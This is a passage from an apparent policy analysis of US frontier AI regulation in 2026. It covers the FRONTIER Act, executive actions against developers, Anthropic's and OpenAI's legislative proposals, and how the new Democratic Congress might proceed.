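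Some of the bill's provisions have broad support. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates supported disclosure and outside audits, and that Congress could move quickly on them. If Congress passed those requirements without preempting state laws, companies that want preemption would lose much of their bargaining power. Their allies therefore have a reason to insist that Congress settle the requirements and preemption together.

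The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and every bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text the next day, but it will get a new number and have to go through the committees again. Obernolte will then be in the minority, so he will need Democrats to schedule even a hearing.

### Federal intervention without a statute

In June 2026, while these bills were pending, the administration made Anthropic suspend access to Claude Fable 5, a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Trump signed the order on voluntary reviews of new models the same month.

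On September 29, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. The next day, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers.

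The FTC inquiry could give some voluntary promises more force than the accord does. The commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it could act against a developer that publicly and falsely claims to have an independent auditor, even though no law required the developer to hire one. Companies still wouldn't have to make the promise.

The administration has consistently opposed binding safety rules that would apply to every frontier developer in advance. It objected to Utah's bill, asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, and offered no federal safety standard of its own. It is not "anti-regulatory" in the everyday sense, since it can force a company to withdraw its newest model, but it has been more willing to intervene against a particular company or ask for voluntary cooperation than to set general rules.

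One argument for this approach is that officials can respond to what a model can do, while legislators have to guess years ahead. Another is that companies with safer products have no extra paperwork. A threshold based on computation would not have singled out Fable 5 for its cyber capabilities.

The drawback of suspending a single developer's model is that other developers don't learn what is forbidden. If two developers had equally dangerous models, the government might suspend only one because it noticed that model first or was already in a dispute with its maker. The other developer could keep operating its model, and the suspended developer could reasonably suspect that it was punished for something else. Anthropic had particular reason to worry about this after its fight with the Pentagon in February.

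The FRONTIER Act would address this problem by making its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to give written reasons and publish each final order, so other developers could see what had gone wrong. But this limit would apply only when the risk is a substantial part of the reason for the restriction. An administration could still restrict a model under other powers, such as export controls, by giving a different justification.

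These interventions all came after Anthropic described the political climate in February. They show that the same administration could be persuaded to act on a dangerous capability, but not that Anthropic's description was wrong at the time. By December, the administration had not turned any of these actions into a rule for the whole industry, which Anthropic had once hoped a pause would lead to.

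### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked for

Anthropic has also drafted a federal bill of its own. The draft leaked in October, which exposed the company to the suspicion Vance had voiced in Paris about large companies that ask for safety rules. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly set out his principles for legislation.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five provisions for a law. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, have the models tested and audited, and accept embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside a company with access similar to an employee's. The law would also govern the pace of frontier AI as a whole and set speed limits to guard against full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement. Such self-improvement could make progress too fast for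 people to check.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act already contains much of the first two principles. Its licensed organisations would do part of the work of embedded evaluators, since they would monitor a developer continuously and could request access to its staff, systems and unredacted records. But the bill has no speed limit. According to Politico, Trahan's revision adds disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. The government could use these to learn how fast a company was moving, but they would not slow it down.

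A speed limit is also the hardest of the five to write into law. To enforce the 60-to-90-day wait Amodei has suggested, a regulator would have to decide which new models are powerful enough to trigger it, and when an engineer using one for coding help is "building" its successor. Companies could avoid the wait under loose definitions by releasing many small upgrades, while strict definitions could make ordinary software work illegal for two months at a time.

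Amodei's proposals met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). One reason may be that he is asking Congress to slow an industry in which his company is among the leaders. A rival two months behind could suspect that a mandatory wait would make it harder to catch up. But the wait would also cost Anthropic money, and Amodei's essay announced voluntary steps by the company.

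OpenAI has accepted parts of this agenda. On September 9 it called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters, going further than it did in 2024, when it argued that Congress should act instead of California. Later that month its chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Amodei's first essay by agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, according to the news agency ANI. Agreeing that companies should pace themselves is much easier than accepting a statute that sets the number of days, so Altman's September statements provide little evidence about whether OpenAI would support the speed limits that Amodei proposed in November.

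OpenAI and Anthropic seem close on outside audits and a national standard. Both endorsed the Illinois audit law, and a federal version would require little more of them. A federal bill that set minimum standards and let states go further would be a harder test of their support, because OpenAI wants federal rules to replace state ones and Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has accepted that they could.

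### A Democratic Congress under a president who may veto

In the November 2026 elections, Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. From January, they can hold hearings, choose which bills reach the floor, and pass any bill in the House that they agree on.

In the Senate, Democrats will need four Republicans to end debate on most bills. Hawley has already sponsored a bill to require testing, so getting four is possible. Overriding a veto would be much harder, because it takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

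Trahan's floor version is therefore likely to need Trump's signature, and it does the opposite of what he asked for in March. He might sign a bill that limits the states more, but Democrats have less reason to offer one now that they control both houses. They could accept a ceiling in return for much stronger federal duties, or keep the floor and look for something else to offer Trump. They could also pass audits and incident reporting without any preemption, which would make him choose between signing and vetoing a bill that most voters would probably like.

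Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) that the threat of a veto is useful because it could push Democrats towards light regulation that addresses the main concerns without holding back innovation. The threat could also persuade Democrats to wait, because a party that expects to win the presidency in 2028 might rather campaign on a veto than settle for a weak law, especially one that would also override California's.

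Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democratic leaders have joined the calls for legislation but have not agreed on who should write it. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one because it would take work away from their committees. The new bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus has more than two dozen members. It can help draft bills and advise colleagues after an incident, but it has no formal power to send a bill to the floor.

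Democrats could attach AI rules to a bill that Trump would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill. Republican leaders failed to attach preemption this way in 2025, but they had a narrower Senate majority. In late 2026, House leaders of both parties backed adding limits on chip exports to that year's defence bill, so this approach can work for AI measures with enough support from both parties.

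Congress can investigate without the president's consent. From January, Democratic committee chairs can subpoena companies' records and make executives testify, and Democrats have signalled that they will look at how AI companies disclose safety incidents. A committee could demand the internal reports on the Hugging Face attack that California's attorney general says OpenAI has not fully provided. It could publish what it found, but it could not fine OpenAI for the attack or order it to change its tests.

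The new majorities also make federal preemption without a safety standard very unlikely for at least two years. That gives states more time to act, and Democrats took full control of six more state governments in the same election. If those states copy SB 53 or the Illinois audit law, a later federal preemption law would have to override more state laws and overcome more opposition. Companies that want one national rule therefore have a reason to compromise soon, perhaps on stricter terms than those in the July bill.
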